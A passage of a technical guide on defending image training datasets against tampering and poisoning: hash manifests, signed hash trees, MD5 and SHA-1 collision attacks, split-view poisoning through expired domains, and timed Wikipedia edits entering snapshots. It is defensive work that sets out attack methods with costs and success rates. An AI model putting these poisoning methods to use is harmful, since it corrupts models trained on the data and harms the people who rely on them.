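If two of the three copies have been altered, the vote selects an altered file only where the two altered versions match. Two unconnected attackers would probably make different changes, so if both altered the same file, all three versions would differ. The defender would then know that something was wrong but not which version to trust. A single attacker who ran the same program on two copies would produce identical files, which would win the vote.

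The figure of 0.00725 assumes that attacks on the copies are independent, which is false if the copies share credentials. Suppose that an attacker has a 0.01 chance of stealing an administrator account that reaches every copy, and that the remaining risks are independent and just large enough to leave each copy's total risk at 0.05. The table shows the probability that an attacker alters a majority of the copies in this case, under full independence, and when every attack comes through the shared account.

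| Number of copies | Independent risks | 0.01 chance of a stolen shared account | All risk from the shared account |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 3 | 0.00725 | 0.0147 | 0.05 |
| 5 | 0.00116 | 0.0106 | 0.05 |

With three copies, a fairly small shared risk doubles the chance of failure. Adding two more copies then helps only a little, and no number of copies can bring the chance of failure below 0.01, because the stolen account can alter them all. A defender with money for two more copies would do better to spend it on separating the accounts.

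Voting can be less safe than trusting a single copy when that copy is much better protected than the rest. If a write-once copy has a 0.001 chance of alteration and two ordinary copies have 0.05 each, all independent, the chance that an attacker alters at least two of the three is about 0.0026, compared with 0.001 for the write-once copy alone. In nearly all of those cases, the two altered ordinary copies outvote a clean write-once copy. The defender should trust the write-once copy and use the others to notice a change sooner or to replace it if the disk fails.

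## Comparing file hashes with a trusted list

A defender who compares two full copies of a dataset has to read both from end to end, and the better protected copy may be on a disconnected disk. With hashes, the defender reduces each file in the reference copy to a short fingerprint once, keeps the list, and later needs only the list and the files in use. Zahálka recommends the hash functions SHA-256 and SHA-512. A SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes, so the hashes of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images fit into 1.6 megabytes, about a hundredth of the size of the images.

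### What SHA-256 guarantees

SHA-256 divides a file into 64-byte blocks. It starts from a fixed public value of 256 bits, mixes in the first block to get a new value, mixes the next block into that, and so on. The value after the last block is the hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one bit of the file changes about half the bits of the hash, and nobody can predict which ones without doing the calculation.

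An attacker could defeat a list of hashes by finding a collision or a second preimage. A collision is any two different files with the same hash, and the attacker can construct both. A second preimage is a different file with the same hash as a file that somebody else made. If an n-bit hash function has no weaknesses, finding a second preimage takes about 2^n attempts. Finding a collision takes only about 2^(n/2), because N files contain about N²/2 pairs and any matching pair is a collision. For SHA-256 these figures are 2^256 and 2^128, both far too many attempts to be feasible.

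Nobody has proved that SHA-256 is this strong. Confidence in it comes from years of failed attacks. According to Leurent and Peyrin's *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, researchers believe that the SHA-2 family, which includes SHA-256, is secure. Accidental matches are not a concern, because the chance that at least two of 50,000 different images share a SHA-256 hash is about 1 in 10^68.

This check detects faint universal perturbations as reliably as obvious ones. Raising one pixel value from 120 to 121 would change a file's hash as thoroughly as replacing the whole picture. The single-pixel backdoor of Alberti and colleagues also changes the hash of every image it alters.

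An image passes only if the perturbation does not change its bytes. This can happen through rounding, since adding 0.3 to a pixel value of 120 has no effect in a file that stores whole numbers. It can also happen at the limits of the pixel range, since a pattern of increases cannot make a pure white picture brighter. These files are identical to their originals, so the attack cannot reach a model through them.

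A mismatch shows that a file has changed, but not how. Two cat pictures that received the same perturbation have unrelated hashes, so the list of mismatches does not reveal that they share a pattern. Re-saving a picture also changes its hash, even if the pixels stay the same. The defender has to look at the pixels to tell a perturbed picture from a re-saved one.

### Binding each hash to a path and a label

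A manifest is a list of every item in a dataset with its path, label and hash. The defender makes and uses it as follows:

1. Hash each item in the reference copy.
2. Write the item's path, label and hash on one line of the manifest.
3. Sign the manifest and store it apart from the data.
4. Before each training run, or as the program reads each file, hash the current items and compare them with the manifest line by line. If anything differs, stop the run.

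The path and label matter because an attacker can do damage without creating any new files. In this made-up example, an intruder has exchanged the contents of the first and third files:

| Path | Label | Hash in the manifest | Hash after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| train/0001.png | cat | 7c1e… | b204… |
| train/0002.png | cat | 3fa9… | 3fa9… |
| train/0003.png | ship | b204… | 7c1e… |
| train/0004.png | ship | e65d… | e65d… |

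The last two columns contain the same four hashes, so a program would miss the swap if it only checked that each file's hash appeared somewhere in the list, or if it sorted both lists of hashes before comparing them. Comparing the hashes for each path reveals both swapped files.

Zahálka tells defenders to compare the hashes of the training data and the reference copy, but does not mention paths or labels. A defender could take this to mean comparing two sets of hashes, and would then miss RandomSwap, one of the attacks in his own experiments. At a poison rate of 0.25, RandomSwap makes up to 6,250 exchanges in CIFAR-10.

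Some existing tools ignore file names on purpose. *Chosen-prefix collisions for MD5 and applications* (Stevens, Lenstra and de Weger, 2012) describes how investigators who seize a hard disk look up each file's hash in lists of known harmless and known harmful files. Ignoring names helps them because a suspect can rename a file. But a training set would pass such a check even if every image had the wrong label, or if an intruder had overwritten all the pictures of black cats with extra copies of the pictures of white cats.

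When the labels are in a separate file, the checking program must also compare the labels that the training program will use with those in the manifest. A simpler option is for the training program to read its labels from the signed manifest, so that editing the separate file has no effect.

The defender also has to look for files that the manifest does not list. The common command-line tool sha256sum, for instance, checks only the files on a list of hashes, so it doesn't detect an extra picture in the folder. Many training programs load whatever is in a folder and would train on the extra picture.

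### One fingerprint for a whole dataset

People often distribute a dataset as a single archive with one hash. If the hash matches, every image in the archive is unchanged. A mismatch doesn't tell the defender which image changed, or whether any did, because repacking the same images in a different order or with new file dates also changes the hash. CIFAR-10's usual download stores the training images in five files of 10,000 each, so hashing those files can only narrow a change down to a group of 10,000. To identify the changed image, the defender has to hash each image separately and use its position in the file as its path.

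Hashing the manifest gives one fingerprint for the whole dataset without this drawback, because the manifest still holds the hash of each item. A hash tree goes further and lets someone check a single image without the full manifest. For four images, the defender calculates

leaf 1 = H(path 1, label 1, hash of file 1), and likewise leaves 2, 3 and 4;

left = H(leaf 1, leaf 2) and right = H(leaf 3, leaf 4);

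root = H(left, right).

The root is the fingerprint of the dataset. If somebody alters image 3, then leaf 3, "right" and the root all change, while "left" stays the same. A defender who has kept the old tree compares the roots and, if they differ, follows the differing branch down to the altered image. For 50,000 images the tree has 16 levels below the root, enough for 2^16 = 65,536 images. Following branches saves a lot of work when one image has changed, but almost none after a Trainwreck attack on a quarter of the images, because nearly every branch differs.

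Hash trees are most useful when many machines share the training. Each machine needs only the 32-byte root from a trusted source. To check an image, it combines the image's leaf with the 16 neighbouring hashes on the path to the root (512 bytes in all), then compares the result with the trusted root. An intruder who controls the storage can't invent 16 hashes that lead from a poisoned image to the right root without breaking SHA-256.

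A hash tree is only as secure as the hash function it uses. Stevens and colleagues point out that the file-sharing programs eDonkey and eMule identify a large file by hashing its pieces of about 9 megabytes and then hashing the list of those hashes. The programs used MD4, an old hash function, for both steps, and files small enough to fit in one piece were most likely open to a collision attack.

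### Signing the manifest

An unsigned manifest on the same server as the images gives little protection, because an intruder who alters the images can hash them again and write a new manifest. Signing prevents this: the defender's software uses a private key to produce a signature from the manifest's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature matches the manifest. The private key should be stored on a machine that accounts with access to the data cannot reach. The public key should be stored in the training program's own settings, because an intruder could replace a key kept next to the data.

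An old manifest's signature stays valid, so an intruder could also replace the current dataset and manifest with last year's, and the hashes would match. This would bring back wrong labels that people have since corrected. The manifest should therefore contain a version number, and the settings for each training run should state which version to expect.

Some teams use a keyed hash instead of a signature. This mixes a secret into the calculation, so an intruder without the secret can't produce a valid result. Turner and Chen (2011), in *Updated Security Considerations for the MD5 Message-Digest and the HMAC-MD5 Algorithms*, name HMAC-SHA256 as a suitable choice for new designs. But every machine that checks a dataset's manifest needs the secret, so anyone who breaks into one of them can forge a manifest.

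Official guidance supports hashing and signing in fairly general terms. ADMIN Magazine's *NSA Releases New Guidance for AI Data Security* lists maintaining data integrity during storage and transport among the ten steps in the joint guidance of May 2025. According to the summary in Cyber Exchange's *National Cyber Security Centre*, the guidance recommends considering hashes as well as signatures for data from outside suppliers, and requiring certification from the provider. A provider's signature shows who released the data and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it was clean. NCSC New Zealand (2026) published further joint guidance in March, which treats AI data, along with models, software and hardware, as part of a supply chain that attackers can exploit.

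A dataset's manifest is a text file, so ordinary signing tools work on it. GnuPG, a free program for signing and encrypting, can sign the manifest and save the signature separately. But Leurent and Peyrin found that GnuPG's legacy branch still used the older hash function SHA-1 by default to certify that a key belongs to a named person. They made two keys, one with a victim's name and one with an attacker's, whose certificates had the same SHA-1 hash. A third party who vouched for the attacker's key therefore unknowingly vouched for the one with the victim's name too. An attacker could use this to pose as a dataset's maintainer. GnuPG's modern branch began rejecting SHA-1 signatures after the two researchers reported the problem.

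Leurent and Peyrin also note that Git, the version-control system most programmers use, is built on SHA-1. Git arranges the hashes of its files in a tree, so a team that keeps its manifest or a small dataset in Git gets a single hash that identifies each version. Newer releases of Git can use SHA-256 instead.

### The gap between checking and use

A hash check can't detect changes made after it runs. Suppose the files pass a check at nine o'clock, and training starts at ten and reads every image 30 times over the next two days. An intruder could swap in poisoned files at half past nine and restore the originals when the run ends, and neither this check nor the next would detect the swap.

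The training program can close the gap by checking each file as it reads it. It loads the file into memory, hashes those bytes, and decodes the same bytes into pixels. If it hashes the file and then reopens it to decode it, an intruder can still change the file in between. Another solution is to copy the dataset to storage that nobody can write to afterwards, check the copy, and train from it.

To save time, some training programs decode each image once, save the pixel arrays to disk and read those arrays on later passes. The manifest does not cover the arrays, so the defender should hash them when the program creates them, or delete them and decode the images again for each run. An intruder who controls the training machine could also replace the checking program with one that always reports a match, so it helps to repeat the check occasionally from a different machine.

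Checking every file takes little time. At 400 megabytes a second, a realistic speed for one core of a modern processor, hashing CIFAR-10 takes under half a second and hashing 100 gigabytes of photographs takes about four minutes. Training has to read every file, so checking the files during training adds no reading.

### How much a spot check can find

Between training runs, a defender may want to check data that is slow or expensive to read, such as a large archive in remote storage, and may be tempted to check only a sample. If m of N files are altered and the defender checks k files chosen at random, the chance of missing every altered file is

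P(miss) = C(N − m, k) / C(N, k), which is close to (1 − m/N)^k when k is small compared with N.

Here C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k files from N. At a poison rate of 0.25, each file chosen has a 75 per cent chance of being clean, so a sample of 20 contains no poisoned files with probability of about 0.75^20, or 0.003. A sample of 1,000 files from a dataset of 50,000 covers 2 per cent of it, so each file has a 98 per cent chance of being left out. If only 5 files are altered, the sample misses all five with probability of about 0.98^5, or 0.90.

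| Altered files out of 50,000 | Chance that 20 files miss them all | Chance that 1,000 files miss them all | Sample needed for a 95 per cent chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12,500 | 0.003 | practically 0 | 11 |
| 2,500 | 0.36 | practically 0 | 59 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.36 | about 2,900 |
| 5 | 0.998 | 0.90 | about 22,500 |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.98 | 47,500 |

Checking a few dozen files is therefore usually enough to detect Trainwreck or a backdoor in 5 per cent of the images, but not an attack on a handful of chosen images. To be fairly sure of finding one of five altered files, the defender has to check nearly half the dataset, so they might as well check all of it.

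Repeated checks improve the chance of detection only if each uses a new sample. A defender who checked a new random sample of 1,000 files every day would have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the five within 30 days, compared with 10 per cent if they checked the same 1,000 files each time. The samples must also be unpredictable, because an intruder who can work out which files will be checked next will avoid altering them.

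### Can a poisoned file match an existing hash?

Zahálka warns against weak hash functions such as MD5. He writes that it may be easy to add data to the beginning or end of a poisoned file so that its MD5 hash matches the original's. He cites Stevens and colleagues for this, but they describe a different attack.

Stevens and colleagues start with any two files, P and P′, and calculate two different endings, S and S′, such that

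MD5(P followed by S) = MD5(P′ followed by S′).

This is a chosen-prefix collision. Finding one took about 2^39 steps, or roughly a day on an ordinary four-core computer of the time. But the attacker has to add something to both files. In Trainwreck, the defender has already recorded the originals' hashes when the intruder arrives. The originals have no ending S, and adding one would change their hashes. The intruder therefore needs a second preimage, which Stevens and colleagues say their method does not provide.

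No practical way of finding a second preimage for MD5 is known. Trying files at random would take about 2^128 attempts, as Aoki and Sasaki, in *Preimage Attacks on One-Block MD4, 63-Step MD5 and More*, note. Turner and Chen give 2^123.4 for the best attack published by 2011, and later work has lowered that only slightly. For long files there is another shortcut, which Kelsey and Schneier, in *Second Preimages on n-bit Hash Functions for Much Less than 2^n Work*, found in the block-by-block design that MD5, SHA-1 and SHA-256 share. For a file of 2^k blocks, it takes about

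k × 2^(n/2 + 1) + 2^(n − k + 1) steps.

In their example, finding a SHA-1 second preimage takes 2^106 steps instead of 2^160, but the file must be 2^60 bytes long, about a billion gigabytes. A 100-kilobyte photograph has only about 1,560 blocks, so k is about 10.6. The last column of the table applies their formula to a photograph of this size.

| Hash function | Length in bits | Steps for a chosen-prefix collision | Steps for a second preimage of a 100-kilobyte file |
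|---|---|---|---|
| MD5 | 128 | 2^39 | about 2^118 |
| SHA-1 | 160 | 2^63.4 | about 2^150 |
| SHA-256 | 256 | 2^128 (no shortcut known) | about 2^246 |

If a computer takes a day to perform 2^39 steps, a billion such computers would need more than a trillion years to perform 2^118. The attacker would also need a matching file for each altered image, and each file would have to open as the poisoned picture. Zahálka's warning is therefore wrong for the attack he describes. Even MD5 hashes would expose Trainwreck if the victim took the photographs and made the manifest before the break-in.

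MD5 is also still good enough to catch accidental damage, and Turner and Chen accept it for that purpose. The repository hosting Stevens and colleagues' paper on breaking MD5 displays an MD5 checksum next to the download.

### When the attacker supplied the original

Collisions do matter if the attacker helped create the original files. Suppose someone contributes photographs to a dataset whose curator uses MD5. Before submitting a photograph, the contributor prepares a clean version and a poisoned version with the same hash. The data that makes the hashes match goes at the end of each file, where most image software ignores it. The curator inspects the clean version, finds nothing wrong, and adds its hash to a signed manifest. Later the contributor, or an accomplice with access to the storage, replaces the clean version with the poisoned one, which will pass every future hash check.

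Stevens and colleagues describe this kind of substitution for forensic lists, where someone gets a harmless picture onto the list of approved files so that an illegal one with the same hash will pass the check. Attackers can also make more than two files with the same hash. The researchers showed this by making 12 PDF documents with the same MD5 hash, each predicting a different winner of the 2008 US presidential election, and publishing the hash beforehand as their forecast. A contributor could similarly prepare several poisoned versions of a photograph and decide later which to use.

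Scripts in Corkami, a public collection of file-format experiments made with Marc Stevens, can now give two different images the same MD5 hash instantly by using precomputed collisions. Doing the same for two arbitrary files still takes several hours. An insider who prepares the dataset before anyone hashes it could use these scripts on every image.

SHA-1 is more expensive to attack. Leurent and Peyrin estimate that a chosen-prefix collision costs $45,000, although they paid $75,000 for theirs, which took two months on 900 graphics processors. Few attackers would spend that on each photograph. But if a supplier delivers the dataset as one archive and the customer records only the archive's SHA-1 hash, a single collision is enough to replace the whole dataset. Recording both an MD5 and a SHA-1 hash helps less than one might expect, because Leurent and Peyrin estimate that matching both would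 cost about $720,000. As far as anyone knows, using SHA-256 from the start prevents all of these attacks.

A curator who has to keep using an older hash function such as MD5 can still stop an attacker's prepared pair of files from colliding. In the best-known demonstration by Stevens and colleagues, a commercial authority signed a website certificate that they had designed to collide with a forged one. They had to predict the serial number and dates that the authority would insert, so a few random digits near the start of the certificate would have defeated them. They advise anyone who signs a document from somebody else to make a small, unpredictable change to it first. For an image, the curator can put a random number in front of the file's bytes before hashing them and record the number in the manifest. Putting the number at the end would not work, because once two files have reached the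 same internal value in MD5, their hashes still match when the same bytes are added to both.

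## Verifying images downloaded from the web

Many of the largest image datasets are published as lists of web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the images themselves. LAION (2024), a non-profit research organisation, publishes one such list, Re-LAION-5B, which has 5.5 billion entries. Curators publish lists because the images would fill hundreds of terabytes, and because copyright and privacy law limit what they can pass on.

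Someone who uses a list of image addresses and captions receives whatever each website sends on the day, which may not be what the curator saw, and gets no reference copy. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) use the term "split-view poisoning" for an attack that exploits this difference. The attacker replaces the picture at an address already on the list. They can't change the caption, which is part of the list, but they can choose addresses whose captions suit them.

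### Buying the website behind a picture

The simplest way to control an address is to buy its domain name. Website owners rent these names, and when an owner stops paying, anybody can buy the name and decide what every address under it returns. The attacker doesn't need to know when a victim will download the dataset, because every download after the purchase gets the attacker's version of the images at those addresses.

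Carlini and colleagues looked up every domain in ten datasets in May and August 2022, from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. In LAION-400M, a 2021 list of 408 million pictures, 0.71 per cent of the pictures were on expired domains. In PubFig, a 2010 list of celebrity photographs, 6.48 per cent were. The researchers then ranked the domains for sale by pictures per dollar. At July 2023 prices, an attacker could have bought control of at least 0.01 per cent of any one of the datasets for less than $60 a year. That is about 41,000 pictures in LAION-400M and 75,000 in COYO-700M, a list of 747 million.

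New lists of image addresses are vulnerable too. On the day COYO-700M came out, an attacker could have bought the domains hosting 0.1 per cent of its images for under $1,000. Its curators had taken nearly a year to collect the addresses, and some of the earliest domains had already expired.

Altering 0.01 per cent of the images is more than enough for a targeted attack, though far too little for an attack like Trainwreck, which needs at least half of them. Carlini and colleagues altered their own copy of LAION-400M and trained a model on it to match pictures with captions. For each of ten labels, such as "apple", they found 1,000 captions that contained the word and belonged to pictures on cheap expired domains, then replaced all 1,000 pictures with the same unrelated one. The trained model gave that picture the chosen label in six of the ten cases. In a second test, they paired harmless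 pictures with captions marked as unsafe, and a safety filter that relied on the model then rejected nine of the ten pictures. Each target required 1,000 altered entries, or 0.00025 per cent of the dataset.

These replacements were not faint perturbations. Nobody looks at every picture in a dataset of hundreds of millions, so the attacker has little reason to keep pixel changes within a limit such as ε = 8.

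### Downloads at risk, and the search for real attacks

An attack on an old list matters only if people still download from it. To check whether they do, Carlini and colleagues bought six expired domains for each dataset and logged requests from August 2022 onward. They answered every request for a picture with a "not found" error, so they poisoned nobody's data.

About 15 million requests came in each month, many from search engines and other crawlers. The researchers counted a visitor as downloading a dataset only if it requested at least 90 per cent of that dataset's pictures on their domains, including at least one on each of the six. At least half of the visitor's requests to those domains also had to be for pictures in that dataset. By this test, they could have poisoned over 800 downloads in six months. Conceptual Captions, a 2018 list of 3.3 million captioned pictures, had at least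 29 downloads a month, and LAION-400M had at least 10. These figures probably understate how much the largest lists are used, because many people download only part of them and so fail the 90 per cent test.

The researchers also looked for signs that somebody had already carried out the attack, by searching for domains that had changed hands since the dataset came out and whose pictures had also changed. In Conceptual Captions, where they had the original files, they checked every domain with more than ten pictures and found three that looked suspicious. One belonged to a speculator who returned an advertisement for every picture. The other two still belonged to their original owners, who had let the registration lapse and had re-encoded their pictures.

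The search of LAION-400M was weaker because nobody had saved the original files. The researchers instead compared numerical summaries of what the pictures showed. By this measure, about 183 million pictures had changed by August 2022. The researchers examined a few thousand of the domains involved, including the 700 with the most changed pictures, and found nothing malicious. A large attack is therefore unlikely, but they could easily have missed an attack on a thousand pictures spread over small domains.

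Evidence of this kind is also hard to collect afterwards, because a server can send different content to different visitors. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) examines Poison Fountain, a real source of poisoned text that generates new text for every request. In 2,000 collected documents, every planted error that the researchers confirmed by hand appeared only once, so searching the web for those errors could not show where the poison had spread. Poison Fountain does not use expired domains or images, but it shows that people now try to poison data scraped from the web.

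### Checking a hash on download

To prevent split-view poisoning, Carlini and colleagues propose adding a SHA-256 hash of each original picture to the list. The downloading program hashes each file the website sends and discards the file if its hash differs from the listed one. Someone who buys an expired domain can then only withhold its original pictures, which were already unavailable because the domain had expired.

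The defence relies on the curator to publish honest hashes and to have calculated them before any attack. It also has a high cost, because websites change their pictures for ordinary reasons. They shrink them, crop them, compress them again or upload sharper versions. Carlini and colleagues had kept the files that somebody downloaded for Conceptual Captions in 2018, and compared them with what the same addresses returned in 2023:

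| Conceptual Captions in 2023 | Images | Share of the original list |
|---|---|---|
| No longer online | 0.4 million | 12% |
| Online but changed | 1.8 million | 55% |
| Online and identical | 1.1 million | 33% |
| Total | 3.3 million | 100% |

Two-thirds of the dataset is lost, mostly because of the check rather than dead links. The check rejects 1.8 million (62 per cent) of the 2.9 million pictures that a user could still download. If the losses came at a steady rate over the five years, the list lost about 20 per cent of its remaining usable pictures each year, and a user who waited two years would get about 64 per cent of the original pictures. A team that expects to need a dataset again should therefore download it early and keep its own copy.

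The loss may also be uneven. If a large photo site recompresses all its pictures, a strict check removes everything from that site, including pictures of whatever subjects were common there.

### What to do with the changed images

Nearly all of the 1.8 million changed pictures are probably harmless. If an attacker had replaced 0.01 per cent of the original list, or 330 pictures, only about 1 in 5,500 of the changed pictures would be poisoned. A random inspection of 1,000 changed pictures would then find no poisoned ones 83 per cent of the time. A failed hash check is therefore weak evidence of an attack, and random inspection is a poor way to follow it up.

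The defender can do better by using the signs that Carlini and colleagues used in their search. The defender can discard a changed picture if its domain registration is newer than the dataset, and keep it if the registration is older. In Conceptual Captions this rule would have removed very little, since only three of the domains with more than ten pictures showed both signs. The rule works only against attackers who buy domains, because someone who breaks into a website, or who owned it all along, can change the pictures without changing the registration.

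Another option is to accept a changed picture if its perceptual hash indicates that it still looks like the original. Carlini and colleagues advise against this because attackers can design a poisoned picture to keep the same perceptual hash. A universal perturbation with ε = 8 might pass the check without special design, since these hashes are meant to ignore such small changes.

A defender who needs the extra pictures can also accept them as a separate, less trusted group. The manifest would record each picture's original hash, new hash and download date. The team could then use the new hash to detect any later change to the picture, and use the record to train a second model without that group if the first one behaves oddly.

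### Which datasets publish hashes

Carlini and colleagues told the curators of all ten datasets about the problem, and the curators of six have since added hashes. The table shows what the curators of each dataset publish, according to the latest available account.

| Dataset | Released | Entries | Hashes of the image files |
|---|---|---|---|
| PubFig | 2010 | 60,000 | Yes, since version 1.2 |
| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | Yes |
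| VGG Face | 2015 | 2.6 million | No |
| Conceptual Captions | 2018 | 3.3 million | Added after the study |
| Conceptual 12M | 2021 | 12 million | Added after the study |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | Added after the study |
| LAION-5B | 2022 | 5.8 billion | Added after the study |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | Perceptual hashes only |
| CommonPool | 2023 | 12.8 billion | Yes |
| OBELISC | 2023 | 353 million | No |

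LAION-5B included hashes from the start, but they were hashes of the address and caption, so they stay the same when somebody replaces the picture. CommonPool is now the largest list in the table. Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) report in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* that its entries include an image hash and that every user has to scrape the web for the pictures. They count 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related lists, half a million of them in October 2024.

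Carlini and colleagues describe LAION's hashes as SHA-256, while LAION writes that it calculated MD5 hashes in early 2023 in response to their study. MD5 hashes would still expose images replaced by a stranger who buys an expired domain, but not a replacement by a website owner who prepared a colliding pair of files before LAION calculated the hashes. Since nobody saved the original files of LAION-400M, its hashes presumably come from a later download. If a picture had been replaced by then, its hash would match the replacement.

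### Whether anyone checks them

Publishing hashes achieves little if the download script doesn't check them. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each of PubFig and FaceScrub. They found only one script for each dataset that could check the hashes, and the PubFig script did so only if the user ran a separate program.

Most people download larger lists with img2dataset, a free tool that made about three-quarters of the requests received by the researchers' domains. Carlini and colleagues added an option to check SHA-256 hashes, but according to PyPI's *img2dataset* page, it is still off by default in 2026. The documentation recommends it to users who want to be "extra safe" and warns that some of the rejected pictures are still good. A dataset's own download script can turn the option on, so users need to check the settings to know whether it is on.

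By default the tool also shrinks each picture to fit 256 by 256 pixels and saves it as a new JPEG file. The saved file no longer matches the published hash, so the team can check that hash only during the download. Afterwards, the team needs a new manifest for the saved files.

By default, the tool calculates the SHA-256 hash of each original picture file it downloads and stores it with the caption. Two teams that downloaded the same list in different years can compare these hashes without exchanging any pictures, which avoids most of the copyright problem. Matching hashes show that the picture did not change between the two downloads. If the hashes differ, the older version is safer to trust, because an attacker may have bought the domain in between.

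Reviewers of the 2023 paper objected that the attack works only where standard protection is missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the previous decade lacked that protection. They also reported that LAION-400M's curators made the hashes optional because many people would rather have an accurate model than a secure one. That preference is understandable for a research project when the check could discard two-thirds of an old dataset, but it is harder to defend for a model that screens pictures for safety.

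### Dead links in 2025 and 2026

People still rely on these lists. LAION's Hugging Face page for the English part of Re-LAION-5B showed 4,269 downloads in one month in mid-2026. The page has no description of the dataset, and so no instruction to check the hashes.

*Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) notes that a large part of LAION's list has become unavailable since its release. *A Matched-Budget Audit Framework for Recaptioned Image-Text Supervision Distributions* (2026) gives figures for DataComp, the family of lists that includes CommonPool. By 3 April 2026 its crawler had tried 371.8 million addresses and downloaded a file from 76.1 per cent of them. Another 6.5 per cent refused access and 6.4 per cent returned "not found".

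The crawler could not find the domain name for 2.9 per cent of the addresses, nearly 11 million. Some of those failures may have been temporary and some of the names may not be for sale, so an attacker could buy only some of these domains. Even so, the share is higher than the 0.09 to 1.51 per cent that Carlini and colleagues found on expired domains in the large lists released since 2021. The 2026 crawl did not measure how many of the downloaded pictures had changed. The 2023 Conceptual Captions comparison is still the clearest measurement of that.

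Researchers have developed ways to handle dead links, but these do not detect poisoned images. *Uncovering Conceptual Blindspots in Generative Image Models Using Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes checking with each server that a picture was available before including it in a sample. *Theia* (2026) describes a downloader for Incidents1M, a list of disaster and accident pictures, that rejects partial downloads and error pages saved as images. When an address fails, the program tries another from the list. An expired domain fails these checks, but an attacker who buys it can pass them by serving a complete, valid picture.

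Where the licence allows a curator to share the images themselves, content addressing is a better way to distribute them. It derives a file's address from a hash of its contents, so a changed file no longer matches its address. *ScatSpotter* (2024), a small image dataset for detecting dog waste, uses this method. Anyone can host a copy, and users don't have to trust the website or remember to turn on a separate check.

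### Edits timed to enter a snapshot

Some datasets avoid split views by distributing a snapshot, a single copy of a website's contents that everyone downloads. Carlini and colleagues show that an attacker can poison a snapshot by changing a page just before the curator copies it, an attack they call frontrunning. They studied Wikipedia, which anyone can edit and many language models train on. Some image lists also include many pictures from its articles.

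Wikipedia's volunteers often undo malicious edits within minutes, so an edit at a random time would rarely enter a snapshot. But the snapshots of English Wikipedia started on the 1st and 20th of each month, and the programs that made them worked through the articles in a fixed order at a nearly constant speed. An attacker could therefore estimate when a program would reach a particular article:

expected time ≈ start of this snapshot + (time the article was copied last time − start of last snapshot).

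A program that reached an article four hours after the start last time would reach it about four hours after the start this time. Most predictions were accurate to within about 30 minutes.

The attacker has to edit an article before the program copies it, but late enough that a volunteer doesn't undo the edit first. Carlini and colleagues multiplied the chances of meeting these two conditions for each article, then averaged the results across articles. They used the earliest plausible copying time to judge whether an edit came too late, and the latest to judge whether a volunteer would already have undone it. With the best timing, malicious edits would have entered the snapshot for 6.5 per cent of English articles. Articles in 22 of the 35 other languages they analysed were easier to poison than those in English.

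The researchers calculated the 6.5 per cent figure from past edits and made none themselves. Wikipedia would probably block anyone who tried to change so many articles. However, the estimate allows only one attempt per article, and an attacker interested in a few articles could try repeatedly.

Hashing a finished snapshot can't detect malicious edits made before the snapshot was taken. Even if a volunteer corrects the live article ten minutes later, the snapshot still contains the malicious version, and every copy of it will match the published hash.

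Carlini and colleagues suggest two defences based on timing. The first is to copy the articles in random order over a longer period. Volunteers took 2.5 hours on average to undo vandalism, so if the copying takes 24 hours, the share of articles protected from a badly timed edit is about

1 − 2.5/24 ≈ 0.90.

The second defence is to delay the snapshot's release by a day and meanwhile apply any corrections that trusted moderators make. Of the malicious edits that volunteers eventually undo, about half are gone within five minutes and 90 per cent within a day, so the delay would cut the number left in the snapshot to about a fifth. Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so even if it doesn't adopt the delay, a team can look up which edits in a snapshot volunteers undid the next day and remove them before training.

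Both defences depend on somebody noticing the edit, so they are weaker for articles that few people read and for languages with few moderators. They would do almost nothing against a picture with a faint perturbation, because a moderator comparing the old and new versions would see no reason to undo the change.

### Agreement between websites

Most of the web has no trusted snapshot and no moderator. Carlini and colleagues suggest that a user could accept a picture and its caption only if they appear on many websites, so that an attacker would have to control several sites instead of one. They leave the details to future work.

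The voting formula used earlier for redundant copies gives a rough idea of the benefit. Suppose that a picture appears on three unrelated websites and that each has a 0.71 per cent chance of being on an expired domain, the share found in LAION-400M. The chance that at least two of them are is about

3 × 0.0071² ≈ 0.00015,

or 1 in 6,600, compared with 1 in 140 for a single website.

But most pictures don't appear on three websites. *Structured Captions Improve Prompt Adherence in Text-to-Image Models (Re-LAION-Caption 19M)* (2025) cites an estimate of 700 million duplicate images in LAION-5B, about 12 per cent of its 5.8 billion entries, and some of those duplicates are probably on the same site. Requiring agreement between websites would therefore discard most of the dataset, a bigger loss than the strict hash check caused in Conceptual Captions.

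Websites that show the same picture often store it at different sizes or compression levels, so their files have different hashes. The user would have to compare how the pictures look, and could miss a faint perturbation. The websites may not be independent either. If ten news sites load a photograph from one agency's server, whoever controls that server controls the photograph on all ten. An attacker who prepares before a list is published can also set up as many websites showing the same altered picture as they can afford.

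## Comparing pixels with the reference copy

A failed hash check shows the defender which files changed. The defender can then subtract the reference copy's pixels from the current ones. The difference can often show whether an intruder poisoned the files or a colleague merely saved them again, and whether thousands of them received the same faint pattern.

### How to compare two images

The defender repeats four steps for each image:

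1. Decode both versions with the same release of the same software.
2. Check that they have the same size and colour format, and convert one if they do not.
3. Subtract the reference pixel values from the current ones to get the residual.
4. Record the largest difference, the share of pixels that changed and the mean squared error.

Small mistakes in the comparison produce false results. *Challenges and Pitfalls of Machine Learning Evaluation and Benchmarking* (2019) points out that OpenCV, a widely used image library, returns colours in the order blue, green, red. If a defender compares this with the usual red, green, blue, an untouched picture of a red car will appear to have changed drastically. Subtracting pixel values also requires a number type that can hold negative values. In unsigned 8-bit arithmetic, 56 − 64 gives 248 instead of −8, and some image functions return 0, which hides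 every pixel that became darker. For PNG files, the defender should also compare the alpha (transparency) values, because an attacker can use them to hide a picture.

The mean squared error (MSE) is the average of the squared residuals. Engineers often convert it into a peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), measured in decibels:

PSNR = 10 × log₁₀(255² / MSE).

A higher PSNR means the two images are more alike. The table shows the measures for three changes to a 32-by-32-pixel colour image.

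| Change | Largest difference | Pixels changed | MSE | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
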